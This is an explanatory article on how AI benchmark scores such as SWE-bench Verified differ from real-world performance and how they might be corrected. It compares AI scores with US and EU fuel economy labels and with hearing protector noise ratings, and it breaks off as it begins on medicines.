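# Adjusting AI Test Scores for Real-World Performance

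## Test scores, performance in use and the corrections between them

AI developers usually report a model's capability as a test score, and anyone who wants to use the model has to work out what that score means for their own tasks. A coding model that scores 60% on a benchmark, for example, seems likely to resolve fewer than 60% of real software issues. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined this gap for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of AI coding. The project maintainers it recruited would have declined to merge roughly half of the AI-written code that passed the test.

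Gaps between test results and performance in use also occur outside AI. The noise rating on a packet of earplugs comes from a laboratory, and workers rarely get that much protection on the job, according to OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. For some products, such as American cars with their fuel economy labels, a regulator publishes a rule for correcting the test figure before the buyer sees it. Could AI test scores be corrected in the same way?

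### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each a resolved issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the scoring. The model receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must change the code to resolve the issue. An automated grader, a program that marks answers right or wrong, then runs two sets of software tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while the second passes on the old code and should still pass after the change, to check that nothing else has broken. The model has no access to either set and gets credit only if every test passes. A score of 60% therefore means that 300 of the 500 code changes passed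 all their tests.

That 60% is a laboratory score, a result obtained under standardised test conditions. Field performance is how well a product or system does its job in actual use, by a stated measure, for stated users and conditions. An adjustment factor is a published rule that turns a laboratory score into an estimate of field performance. It can be a multiplier, a fitted equation or a fixed deduction. Engineers also use the term derating for reducing a laboratory rating by a set percentage to allow for conditions of use.

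NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work at the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (how well it would do across all similar questions). Generalized accuracy is more uncertain, because a different sample of questions might have favoured a different model. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Neither figure measures performance in use, because the similar questions would still have the same grader and test conditions.

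Current guidance mostly doesn't explain how to estimate performance in use from test scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice about draft guidance, describes automated benchmarks as common but unable to serve every purpose of evaluation. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI measurement bodies, excludes the interpretation of results from the scope of its best-practice document.

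### Field performance of what, for whom?

The definition above includes the words "by a stated measure, for stated users and conditions" because field performance depends on all of them. A project maintainer might measure the share of AI-written changes that are fit to merge, while a company might measure the hours its engineers save. The same model will have a different figure for each, and neither is its true performance. Until someone specifies the users, the tasks and the outcome, field performance is undefined and there is nothing for an adjustment factor to estimate.

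*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) gives a formal condition for when a benchmark provides enough evidence for a decision. A benchmark records evidence about each system, and a decision assigns each system an action, such as deploying it or holding it back. The benchmark is complete for that decision if the same action is right for all systems with the same evidence. If two models both score 60% but only one is fit to deploy, the score is not enough to tell which one. No formula applied to the score alone can fix this, because it would give both models the same result.

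The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a study of language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm or empathetic. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable counterparts.

Adding an error margin to a test score does not make it a reliable guide to performance in use either. In the controlled experiments of *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, ranges built from benchmark data contained the true value 94.98% of the time for the response that the benchmark measured, but 10.07% of the time for an unmeasured response that mattered in deployment.

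### Where the gap comes from

An AI product can perform differently in use than in testing because the cases differ, success is judged by a different standard, or people use the product differently from the testers. Most gaps probably have more than one of these causes.

Changing the test cases can affect scores even when nothing else changes. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, lets AI agents check their work on visible development cases and then scores them on hidden ones. The three strongest models in the comparison would score 64 instead of 48 if graded on the visible cases. One software attempt in seven passed every visible check and then scored zero on the hidden workloads. The gap was much smaller where the visible cases resembled the hidden ones. In five of nine such tasks, the visible score was at most 3.1 points higher. Both the 64 and the 48 are laboratory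 scores, so the 16-point drop doesn't directly measure performance in use, but it gives a sense of how large the effect of changing cases can be.

Performance in use also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a hypothetical model scores 90% on small bug fixes and 30% on changes that span several files. It would score 60% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. A firm whose work is four-fifths multi-file changes should expect 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 30 = 42%, and a firm with the opposite mix should expect 78%. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes correcting headline scores in this way, by keeping the score for each domain and replacing the benchmark's weights with weights that match actual use.

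The same paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect benchmarks that weight everything equally to overstate performance. It represents tasks as points on a line divided into gaps of uneven length, with the AI model less reliable in the longer gaps. A benchmark that samples every gap equally gives short and long gaps the same weight, but users' tasks fall in the long gaps more often because those gaps take up more of the line. If the break points fall at random (a Poisson process), the average error variance that users meet is twice the benchmark's figure. This result depends on a simplified model of tasks, so it does not justify doubling real error rates.

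A difference in the standard of success can raise or lower a score. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, a sixth of the whole benchmark. Many of the tests were too strict, which makes a model look worse than it is. In one case the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

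Lax tests inflate scores. OpenAI had advised developers to move to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the advice. Some of the tests were again too strict, but human reviewers also judged that the tests for 9.4% of the benchmark covered too little of the requested feature. Such tests let through incomplete fixes that a maintainer who reads the code may reject.

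Performance in use also depends on the user, and contraception has the clearest vocabulary for this. The Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation on reproductive health, defines a perfect-use failure rate, which covers only women who use a method consistently and correctly, and a typical-use rate, which covers everyone who uses it, including those who skip pills. Both rates measure the same outcome for the same product and differ only in how people use it.

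An AI model's test score depends on the prompt, on the scaffold (the software around the model that gives it tools and manages its steps) and on how much computing power the model may spend on an answer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that these settings often differ from the ones in deployed products. A product with a cheaper setup may do worse than the score suggests, but a user can also do better than the testers did. In METR's comparison, the AI had one attempt at each issue, whereas human developers usually revise their code after feedback. METR also thinks better prompting would likely fix many of the faults that maintainers found. For some uses, the adjustment factor should therefore raise the score.

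### The forms a correction can take

Product regulators and health agencies have dealt with such gaps in several ways:

- A single multiplier. Makers of electric cars in the United States may multiply driving range from the basic two-cycle test by 0.7, so 300 miles on the test becomes 210 on the label. The provision is in the eCFR's *Calculation of fuel economy and CO2 emission values for labeling*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations.
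- A fitted equation. For most petrol cars, the same regulation lets makers put the test result into an equation whose intercept and slope the regulator derived from fuller tests of earlier vehicles.
- Separate factors by product type. In 1998 NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, recommended a derating of hearing protector labels that varied with the type of protector, as NIOSH's *Individual Fit-testing Recommendation for Hearing Protection Devices* (2025) recalls.
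- Two figures side by side. Merck Manuals' *Comparison of Common Contraceptive Methods* lists the pill at 0.3% pregnancies in the first year with perfect use and 9% with typical use.
- Measurement on the spot. Since 2025 NIOSH has recommended that employers test the fit of hearing protectors on each worker, in place of derating the label.

These forms make different assumptions. A multiplier assumes that every product loses the same proportion of its score. An equation allows the loss to vary with the score. Separate factors allow it to vary with product type but require field data for every type. When two figures are printed, the reader must judge which one applies. A fit test needs no assumption about the average worker because it measures the person who will wear the device. The nearest equivalent for AI would be for buyers to run the model on a sample of their own tasks and check the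 results by their own standard.

### Level and ranking

A correction can aim at the level of a score (how well will this product do?) or at the ranking (which product will do better?). The two come apart more easily than one might think. Here are two invented coding models, A and B:

| | Laboratory score | After a common multiplier of 0.7 | After separate factors (0.5 for A, 0.8 for B) |
|---|---|---|---|
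| Model A | 80 | 56 | 40 |
| Model B | 60 | 42 | 48 |

The common multiplier changes both levels but leaves A ahead, as would any positive multiplier or any equation in which a higher score always gives a higher estimate. Only a correction that differs between the two models, as in the last column, can put B ahead.

A common multiplier doesn't help a buyer who has already decided to buy one of the two models choose between them. It does matter to a buyer who requires a model to succeed at least half the time, because both models meet that threshold on their laboratory scores, but only A does after the multiplier is applied.

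There is a reasonable case for using benchmarks only to rank models. *ImageNet* is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers long used to test image recognition. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that error rates on ImageNet do not reliably predict error rates on other image collections, but that models with higher ImageNet scores also tend to do better on those collections. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark built from synthetic library records, makes a similar case with 24 embedding models, which convert text into numbers so that programs can compare meanings. On a subject-labelling task, the models ranked in a similar order on SHELF and on two collections of real records. In an earlier run with fewer models, the rank correlations were 0.877 and 0.777, where 1 would mean an identical order.

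*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared how models ranked on tests of common sense with how they ranked on the language tasks those tests should help to predict. Models typically moved by six or seven places between the two rankings, and the two top threes had little overlap. The comparison included some small and fairly old models, such as the 1-billion-parameter version of Pythia from 2023, so it may not describe today's leading systems well.

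The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that the ImageNet and *SHELF* comparisons changed the material but kept the same kind of task, while the common-sense comparison changed the task itself. If so, a ranking should carry over best to jobs that closely resemble the test. However, all three works compare one laboratory score with another, and actual use also changes the users and the standard of success.

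Even on a single benchmark, one model's scores can follow a different pattern from the rest. Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranks eighth on *OWE-Bench*, but it would rank fifth if the benchmark ranked models by their visible cases. Multiplying every model's visible score by the same number would leave it in fifth.

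## Fuel economy labels in the United States and Europe

Every new car in the United States carries a window sticker with two fuel economy estimates in miles per gallon (mpg), one for city driving and one for highway driving. Both start as laboratory scores. A driver follows a set pattern of speeds with the car on a dynamometer, a kind of treadmill for cars. The city pattern represents commuting in Los Angeles in the 1960s and averages 21 mph. The highway pattern dates from 1974 and never exceeds 60 mph. Both tests are run at about 75°F with the air conditioning off.

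The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides how to convert these results into label figures. Its *Fuel Economy Labeling of Motor Vehicles* (2006), the rule behind today's labels, gives the estimates two purposes: to let buyers compare cars, and to tell them roughly what mileage to expect. EPA said the labels had served the first purpose better than the second.

### The flat deductions of 1984

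In 1984, the EPA took 10% off every city result and 22% off every highway result, starting with 1985 models, because data from cars in use showed that drivers were getting lower mileage than the tests indicated. A car that got 40 mpg on both tests would have been labeled 36 mpg city and 31 mpg highway.

The percentages then stayed the same for more than two decades while driving changed. The national speed limit of 55 mph ended, roads became more congested and more cars had air conditioning. By 2006, about 28% of miles were driven at speeds above 60 mph, which neither test reached. Both tests also kept acceleration below 3.3 mph per second because early dynamometers couldn't handle more, but drivers on the road reached 11 or 12. Only about a fifth of driving took place at temperatures between 70 and 80°F.

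New percentage deductions could have corrected the labels' average error, but they would not have accounted for how much that error varied between cars. Many hybrids saved fuel by switching off the engine when the car slowed or stopped, but many of those engines kept running in cold weather when the heater was on. A flat 10% deduction in effect assumed that hybrids kept their full advantage over other cars in winter.

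### Five tests and an allowance

Congress ordered EPA in 2005 to update the deductions. EPA replaced them with a method that measures more of the conditions directly by adding three existing exhaust emissions tests.

| Test | Top speed (mph) | Peak acceleration (mph per second) | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 58 | 3.3 | 75°F |
| Highway | 60 | 3.3 | 75°F |
| High speed and hard acceleration | 80 | 8.5 | 75°F |
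| Air conditioning | 55 | 5.1 | 95°F |
| Cold | 58 | 3.3 | 20°F |

The method works in fuel per mile and weights each test by how often its conditions occur on the road. For the city label, the formula is:

city mpg = 0.905 / (starting fuel per mile + running fuel per mile)

Starting fuel is the extra fuel an engine burns after standing, spread over an average city trip of 4.1 miles. Running fuel weights driving in mild weather, including a small share of hard acceleration, at 0.82 and driving in the cold at 0.18. It then adds about 14% of the extra fuel the car burned in the air-conditioning test. The factor of 0.905 lowers the result by a further 9.5% to account for effects that a dynamometer doesn't reproduce, such as hills, wind, rough roads, snow, soft tyres and heavy loads.

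These weights are estimates of how Americans drive, and EPA changed several between the proposal and the final rule. It raised its estimate of the average city trip from 3.5 miles to 4.1 based on records of 668,000 trips in Atlanta. It cut the weight on cold running from 0.30 to 0.18 after tests of several cars at three temperatures. Honda pointed out a mistaken assumption about earlier changes to the test procedures, which helped reduce the allowance from 11% to 9.5%.

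Honda also objected more broadly that EPA had not validated the formula on individual cars, that the new tests were extreme, and that the method might penalise efficient technology. EPA replied that every method has to assume something about how cars respond to conditions, and that five tests require fewer assumptions than two. For example, results at 20°F and 75°F give a better estimate for 50°F than the 75°F result alone. Compared with the old labels, the new method lowered city figures by an average of 10.8% for conventional cars and 22.3% for hybrids. EPA argued that the lower figures for hybrids reflected real losses. This seems right to me as a matter of engineering, since hybrids' engines did behave differently in the cold, but it doesn't fully answer the objection that the formula had not been validated on individual cars.

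A similar scheme for AI would test each model under several real-world conditions, such as vague instructions or a small computing budget, and weight the results by how often users encounter each condition.

### The short-cut equation

Running all five tests on every version of every car would be expensive, so EPA also provided a short cut. It applied the five-test formula to 615 recent cars and fitted a curve that predicts the answer from the ordinary city or highway test alone:

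label mpg = 1 / (intercept + slope / test mpg)

The eCFR currently lists an intercept of 0.004091 and a slope of 1.1601 for the city, and an intercept of 0.003191 and a slope of 1.2945 for the highway. For a car that achieves 40 mpg on the city test, the label figure is 1 / (0.004091 + 1.1601/40), or about 30.2 mpg.

| Test result | City label | Ratio to test | Highway label | Ratio to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
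| 20 mpg | 16.1 | 0.81 | 14.7 | 0.74 |
| 40 mpg | 30.2 | 0.76 | 28.1 | 0.70 |

The more economical car loses a larger share of its score because part of the adjustment is a fixed amount of fuel. Over 100 miles of the city test, the 40 mpg car burns 2.5 gallons and the 20 mpg car burns 5. The equation adds 16% to each figure and then a fixed 0.41 gallons, which is a proportionally larger increase for the 40 mpg car. Some real loads probably work this way, since cooling a small car's cabin may take nearly as much fuel as cooling a large one's.

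No single multiplier would fit both cars. Applying the 20 mpg car's ratio to the other car would give a label of 32.2 mpg, which is 2 mpg too high.

The equation still gives the same estimate for all cars with the same test result, and only 14 of the 615 cars used to fit it were hybrids. Its city estimates for those hybrids averaged 35.1 mpg, compared with about 33 mpg from the five tests. An AI adjustment factor fitted mostly to chatbots could produce inaccurate scores for coding agents for the same reason.

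### Safeguards

Since the 2011 model year, makers have had to show that the short cut suits their cars, using the check in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for determining the fuel economy label calculation method*. Makers already run all five tests on a representative of each test group, a family of cars that share an emissions certificate. If the five-test city figure is more than 4% below the short-cut figure, the maker must use the full method for both city and highway labels. For example, a car with a short-cut figure of 30.2 mpg fails if the five tests put it below about 29.0. For the highway figure, the margin is 5%. The check only detects labels that are too high, but a maker whose car does better than the short-cut equation predicts can choose to run the full tests and use the higher figure.

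EPA must also update the coefficients periodically and announce new ones at least six months before they apply. The original city values were 0.003259 and 1.1805, which would have given the 40 mpg car 30.5 mpg instead of 30.2. EPA planned to refit the curve to at least three recent model years of five-test results. Refitting keeps the shortcut consistent with the five tests, but if the five-test weights become outdated, the refitted curve will have the same error.

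For that reason, EPA also promised to review the whole method every few years. It warned that drivers' fuel records can show whether the estimates are accurate but not how to correct them. Correcting them also requires data such as speeds, trip lengths and temperatures. AI developers would face the same difficulty if they knew how often their models failed in use but not what users had asked for.

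For electric cars, makers by default apply the 0.7 multiplier mentioned earlier to the city and highway ranges separately. In an example from EPA's *Fuel Economy and EV Range Testing*, the adjusted ranges are 168 miles for the city and 140 for the highway. Weighting them at 55% and 45% gives the 155 miles shown on the label.

A maker can instead run the full tests, or ask EPA to approve a factor based on its own cars in use. The data should come from multiple cars with different drivers, on representative routes and in representative conditions, and the approved factor covers only models that the data properly represent. This option rewards makers for collecting field data, but a maker whose cars lose more than 30% can keep the default, while one whose cars lose less has a reason to apply for its own factor. If makers act on that incentive, electric car labels will be too generous on average.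 The rules do allow a maker to lower a label if it thinks the figure is unrepresentative.

Makers supply the test data themselves, and EPA confirms about 15% of the results.

The American correction was probably also easier to adopt because it doesn't affect the fuel economy standards that each maker's fleet has to meet. The law ties passenger-car standards to test procedures from 1975, so a lower rating on the label may put off buyers but doesn't bring the maker closer to a penalty.

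### How well the US labels match drivers' records

In 2006, EPA compared the new labels with several sets of road data. The closest match was with estimates from the Federal Highway Administration. The five-test method implied an average of 19.9 mpg for all cars and light trucks on the road, and the estimates ranged from 19.7 to 19.9. This match is also the least informative, because EPA had used the same estimates to set the 9.5% allowance.

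Drivers' own records are a more independent check. EPA compared both the old labels and the new short-cut labels with 8,180 mileage estimates that the public had submitted to a website run by Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

| Type of car | Drivers' average (mpg) | Old label | Drivers against old label | New label | Drivers against new label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional petrol | 23.8 | 24.1 | −1.4% | 21.7 | +9.1% |
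| Hybrid | 43.2 | 47.1 | −8.2% | 40.5 | +6.3% |
| Diesel | 41.8 | 40.1 | +4.3% | 35.3 | +18.3% |

For petrol cars, the old flat deductions came closer to these drivers' results than the new method did. But the new labels reduced the difference between the errors for petrol cars and hybrids from 6.8 percentage points to 2.8. Diesels remained an outlier. The drivers were volunteers, and people who log their mileage may drive more economically than most.

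Professional testers got lower mileage than the volunteers. The new short-cut labels were about 3% above the combined results of *Consumer Reports*, a product-testing magazine, for 303 cars, and 6.7% above those of the American Automobile Association for 61. The *Consumer Reports* average combines two large errors that nearly cancel out. The magazine measured 14.2 mpg in the city, against 18.0 on the label, and 29.3 on the highway, against 24.7. Its city and highway routes may have been more extreme than typical driving, but a label that is right on average could still badly mislead a buyer who drives only in heavy traffic.

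These comparisons all use averages, so they don't measure how much mileage varies among drivers of the same model. EPA expects mileage to vary with driving style, climate, traffic, load and maintenance, and the label design it adopted in 2006 included a warning that buyers' mileage would vary. Buyers can't tell from that warning whether to expect a difference of 5% or 30%.

### Europe's uncorrected figure

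European rules mainly use grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre (g/km), which rise in proportion to the fuel a car burns. The official figure comes from a laboratory test called the WLTP, with no general adjustment for road conditions. The WLTP began to replace an older test in 2017, after the gap between the older test's results and those on the road had grown from 4% to about 37%.

The EU measures the gap between test results and real-world fuel use instead of correcting the test figure. Since 2021, new cars have had to carry a monitor that records lifetime fuel use and distance. Workshops read it during repairs, inspectors read it at periodic checks if the owner consents, and some cars send the data wirelessly, as the European Environment Agency's *Real-world emissions from cars and vans* describes. Manufacturers and national authorities then send the readings to the European Commission,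 the EU's executive.

The European Commission's first report on these data found that real emissions were 23.7% above the official figure for petrol cars and 18.1% above it for diesels. Plug-in hybrids, which have an engine and a battery that drivers can charge from the mains, emitted about 3.5 times their official figure.

*On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), a study by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), covers a larger sample of about 8 million cars registered from 2021 to 2023. Real-world emissions from cars with combustion engines, including ordinary hybrids, were 18% above the official figure for 2021 registrations and 19% above it for 2023. For plug-in hybrids, they were 265% above it for 2021 and 401% above it, or about five times the official figure, for 2023.

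The two analyses differ noticeably on petrol cars, where the ICCT figure for 2021 is 17.8%. Early readings probably come from an unusual mix of cars. The monitoring data for 2023 covered only 13% of new combustion cars. The raw average gap that year was about 23%, but it fell to 19% once Díaz and colleagues weighted each type of car by its share of registrations. Logs from the first users of a new AI model could be misleading for a similar reason.

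The gap also depends on which drivers are measured. On Spritmonitor, a German website where motorists record their own fuel use, the gap for 2023 was only 12%. The website's users mostly drive private cars. Company cars make up around 60% of new registrations in Europe, and earlier research found that their gaps were about 8 percentage points larger.

A flat 19% correction would still treat makers unequally. Across the three years, Toyota's combustion cars exceeded their official figures by 9% on average and Renault's by 26%. At those averages, a Toyota and a Renault both officially rated at 120 g/km would emit about 131 and 151 g/km respectively, but the flat correction would put both at about 143.

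### The utility factor

Europe does build one assumption about use into its official figures. For plug-in hybrids, the laboratory measures emissions with the battery in use and again once it has run down. Regulators then combine the two results with a utility factor, the share of distance that they assume people drive in battery mode:

official CO2 = utility factor × CO2 in battery mode + (1 − utility factor) × CO2 in engine mode

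The utility factor comes from a curve that rises with the car's electric range. *Good on Paper* (LeRaffl, 2026), a blog analysis, gives the example of a car that emits almost nothing on its battery and 160 g/km on petrol. Its official figure is 40 g/km with a utility factor of 75%, and 120 g/km with a factor of 25%.

Drivers charge their cars much less than the curve implied. The campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) put the official electric share at about 84% and the observed share at about 27%, according to Particle.news' *Plug-In Hybrids Emit Nearly Five Times Official Levels, Major EU Study Finds*. LeRaffl's example car would emit 26 g/km at the official share and 117 g/km at the observed share. The wrong assumption about charging alone would therefore produce most of a fivefold gap, even if both laboratory measurements were perfect. T&E also found that engines often start during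 supposedly electric driving.

Öko-Institut's *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions of plug-in hybrid vehicles*, a separate study of about one million plug-in hybrids, reached a similar conclusion. It reports average fuel use of 5.9 litres per 100 km, not far below the figure of about 7 litres for combustion cars, and gives the low share of electric driving as the main reason.

The gap between official and real emissions has continued to grow. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reports, from T&E's analysis of 220,000 cars, that plug-in hybrids from 2024 emitted 145 g/km on average, against an official 24. For 2023 the figures were 138 and 28. The official figure fell while real emissions rose, probably in part because newer cars have longer electric ranges and the curve overstates how much their owners drive on electricity.

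### The fight over revising it

The EU planned to lower the assumed electric share in two steps, in 2025 and 2027. The first took effect, and the second was due to start on 29 November 2026 for newly approved models, but the Commission proposed a delay the day before. *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030* (Potter) explains that cars with an electric range of at least 80 km would keep the 2025 share until January 2030. Regulators would then update the share regularly using real driving data. The proposal is not yet law, and a committee of member states is due to vote on it on 8 December.

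Unlike the American label, the European figure counts towards binding targets. Each maker must keep the average official emissions of its new cars below a limit. LeRaffl gives the penalty as €95 per car for each g/km over the limit, so a maker that sells a million cars and misses by 5 g/km would owe €475 million. A lower utility factor raises the official emissions of every plug-in hybrid, so the maker has to sell more battery-electric cars or cut emissions elsewhere.

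Carmakers have asked the EU to cancel the corrections. Heute's *EU lockert Vorgaben für Plug-in-Hybride* (2026) reports that they say a delay gives them certainty for planning, but they want a permanent solution. The Commission says it wants to keep its emissions calculations consistent over time and reduce paperwork. Another argument is fairness to careful owners. In a Swiss government release, a researcher named Elser warns that overly conservative assumptions could make plug-in hybrids unattractive to manufacturers, even though a regularly charged one can be much cleaner than a pure combustion car.

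The carmakers' association ACEA has also questioned the field evidence. According to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*, ACEA called the drivers' own reports used in an earlier ICCT study "not fully representative" and pointed to the on-board monitors as the only official source. That objection is much weaker now that the monitors cover millions of cars and show a larger gap than the drivers' reports did. A stronger objection is that the published data stop at 2024 registrations, so they measure the old factor's error but can't yet show how much of it the 2025 revision removed.

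Critics reply that a delay would weaken the climate targets. German researchers estimated that suspending the adjustments could add up to 25 million tonnes of CO2 in Germany, according to The Driven's *Real-world fuel consumption of plug-in hybrids is 300% higher than official ratings* (2026). The critics have the stronger case on the size of the error, because even a large improvement since 2025 would be unlikely to close a sixfold gap. Elser's point about careful owners is a good reason to print separate battery and engine figures for buyers. It is a weaker reason to keep a high utility factor in the fleet average, which should reflect how all owners charge their cars, including those who rarely do.

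The European Commission has until the end of 2026 to assess a mechanism that would adjust each maker's emissions results from 2030, using data from the monitors in its cars on the road. Díaz and colleagues argue that the mechanism could start in 2027. In their version, a maker whose gap had grown would face a tighter target in later years to make up for the excess emissions.

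## Hearing protectors, medicines and crash ratings

A car burns a measurable amount of fuel on every trip, so anyone with its fuel records can check the fuel economy on its label. It is harder to observe how well an earplug, a medicine or a car body protects someone. Workers can't tell how many decibels their earplugs block, patients don't know how they would have done on a different drug, and most cars never have a serious crash. Any correction to these products' test results has to come from special studies, and regulators have responded to those studies in quite different ways.

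### The noise rating on the packet

Since 1979, the EPA has required every hearing protector sold in the United States to carry a Noise Reduction Rating (NRR), in decibels. The decibel scale is logarithmic, so a reduction of 10 dB removes 90% of the sound energy and one of 20 dB removes 99%.

*Personal attenuation ratings versus derated noise reduction ratings for hearing protection devices* (Murphy, Gong and Karch, 2022) describes how laboratories measure the noise reduction rating. An experimenter fits the protector on ten people, three times each, and finds the quietest sounds they can detect with and without it. The difference is the protection, or attenuation. To get the rating, laboratories subtract two standard deviations from the average attenuation, which gives a level of protection that about 98% of people should get or exceed. They then subtract another 3 dB because workplace noises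 differ in pitch.

A hearing protector's rating includes a generous safety margin, but the margin only reflects how much protection varies from person to person when an expert fits the protectors, and workers fit their own.

NIOSH's *Criteria for a Recommended Standard* (1998) summarises two decades of field studies, most of which tested workers' hearing while they wore their protectors as they did on the job. In two of NIOSH's own studies, earplugs provided less than half the attenuation measured in the laboratory. Across a larger set of studies, the laboratory ratings were 140% to 2,000% too high. At 2,000%, an earplug rated at 21 dB would provide 1 dB. Canadian Audiologist's *The Quantification and Reporting of Hearing Protection Attenuation* (2017), by a former head of NIOSH's hearing loss section, gives the range as 5% to 2,000%, apparently for the same review.

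More recent measurements can show equally large shortfalls. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Earplugs in Preventing Noise-Induced Hearing Loss* (2021) covers a car parts factory in China where the earplugs had a label value equivalent to 23 dB of noise reduction, but the median worker got 5 dB. The earplugs made no measurable difference for 37% of workers, and only five workers reached the label value.

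Much of this depends on fit. A foam earplug works only if the wearer rolls it thin and pushes it in far enough to seal the ear canal as it expands. Pre-moulded plugs leave gaps more easily, while earmuffs are hard to put on incorrectly.

### Percentages off the label

In 1983, OSHA told its inspectors to take 50% off a hearing protector's rating when enforcing the rules on quieter machinery. NIOSH's 1998 deratings, which followed the field data more closely, were 25% for earmuffs, 50% for formable earplugs such as foam ones, and 70% for all other earplugs.

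Both rules also require a 7 dB deduction when employers measure noise with A-weighting, as most do. This sound meter setting discounts low-pitched sound, and its readings are written as dBA. The rating was designed for a different setting, called C-weighting.

Canadian Audiologist gives the example of a worker in 95 dBA of noise whose hearing protector is rated at 29 dB. OSHA's rule gives (29 − 7) / 2 = 11 dB of protection, which leaves 84 dBA at the ear. NIOSH's rule for foam earplugs gives 29 × 0.5 − 7 = 7.5 dB, which leaves 87.5 dBA.

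| Rule | Estimated protection (dB) | Noise at the ear (dBA) |
|---|---|---|
| Label, less 7 dB | 22 | 73 |
| OSHA, all types | 11 | 84 |
| NIOSH, earmuffs | 14.75 | 80.25 |
| NIOSH, formable earplugs | 7.5 | 87.5 |
| NIOSH, other earplugs | 1.7 | 93.3 |

OSHA and NIOSH both halve the noise reduction rating of foam earplugs, but OSHA subtracts 7 dB before halving and NIOSH subtracts it afterwards. NIOSH therefore credits the earplugs with 3.5 dB less protection. That difference is enough to put the worker's estimated exposure above 85 dBA, the level from which OSHA considers repeated exposure hazardous, by NIOSH's method and below it by OSHA's.

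OSHA doesn't always apply its own correction in full. In a letter to an earplug company, OSHA (2021) explained that it halves the rating when it considers whether an employer should install engineering controls, such as quieter machines or sound barriers, but subtracts only the 7 dB when it checks whether the earplugs are adequate. OSHA therefore credits the same earplug with 11 dB for the first purpose and 22 dB for the second. Using the lower figure for engineering controls seems sensible, because it makes it harder for employers to hand out earplugs instead of reducing the noise. The higher figure is hard to defend on the field evidence, because a worker with badly fitted earplugs needs the correction in both cases.

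Brazil, Australia and New Zealand changed the test instead of derating its results. Their laboratories let inexperienced people fit the protectors themselves, and their regulators apply no derating. One foam earplug with an American rating of 33 dB gets 18 dB when untrained people fit it. NIOSH also preferred this kind of test, and in 1998 it offered its deratings only for products without such data. In 2009 the EPA proposed a new label based on tests with trained users, arguing that inexperienced test subjects would soon become experienced. In 2021 OSHA was still unsure of the proposal's status.

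Derating can also change what people buy. According to *Evaluating hearing protectors*, in the trade magazine ISHN, buyers who can count only half of a product's rating tend to choose the product with the highest rating. A worker who then fits it properly may be unable to hear alarms or colleagues. Canadian Audiologist recommends a sound level of 70 to 80 dBA at the ear and warns that overprotected workers often lift an earmuff or pull out a plug to talk.

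### Why NIOSH withdrew its deratings

By the 2010s, employers could buy equipment that measures how much noise a protector blocks for the person wearing it. Murphy and colleagues used results from four studies with such equipment to check whether derated labels predicted the protection individuals got. They derated the labels mainly with OSHA's formula. The table gives the share of people whose protection was below the derated value, before and after training.

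| Group | Training | Below derated value before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 878 Chinese factory workers | Individual | 63% | 1% |
| 111 US Marine recruits | Video | 22% | 16% |
| 105 US Marine recruits | One-to-one demonstration | 30% | 0% |
| 105 US Marine recruits | Both | 30% | 3% |

The derated value was too high for many people before training and far too low for most of them afterwards. In an earlier study at the same Marine base, 20 of 35 recruits got more than the 33 dB of protection on the label after an expert showed them how to insert the earplugs. Someone with a poor fit can gain 25 or 30 dB by improving it, so no single derating percentage could be accurate for the same earplug both before and after a short lesson.

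The figures before training are worse than they would be for whole workforces, because the researchers mostly retested people who had failed a first fit test or inserted the earplugs badly. The tests were also scheduled, so people may have taken more care than they do on a normal shift. Even allowing for both problems, the derated value is still a poor prediction for individuals. Murphy and colleagues accept that it gives a rough minimum for most of a workforce, which is closer to what OSHA needs when it considers engineering controls.

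NIOSH cited this study, among others, when it replaced its deratings with fit testing in January 2025. It had described individual testing as the ideal in 1998, but nobody sold suitable equipment then, so it used deratings as a substitute.

OSHA's *Hearing Protector Fit Testing* (2026) calls the fit test a best practice but doesn't require it, and employers must still use the label or another approved laboratory method to decide which products to offer. The worker picks one of these products and takes the test, which lasts a few seconds with some systems and five to ten minutes with others. The individual result needs no derating, and if it is too low, the tester can retrain the worker or try another product.

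A fit test measures how well someone can wear earplugs, but a supervisor still has to find out how long they stay in. NIOSH estimated in 1998 that a protector that can reduce noise by 30 dB would provide only 15 dB of protection over an eight-hour day if the worker took it off for 30 minutes.

### Medicines and ordinary care

A drug's label reports the benefit measured in clinical trials. Unlike the mileage on an American car's window sticker, that figure is not adjusted for ordinary use, and the FDA, the US medicines regulator, publishes no general factor for converting trial results into results in ordinary care.

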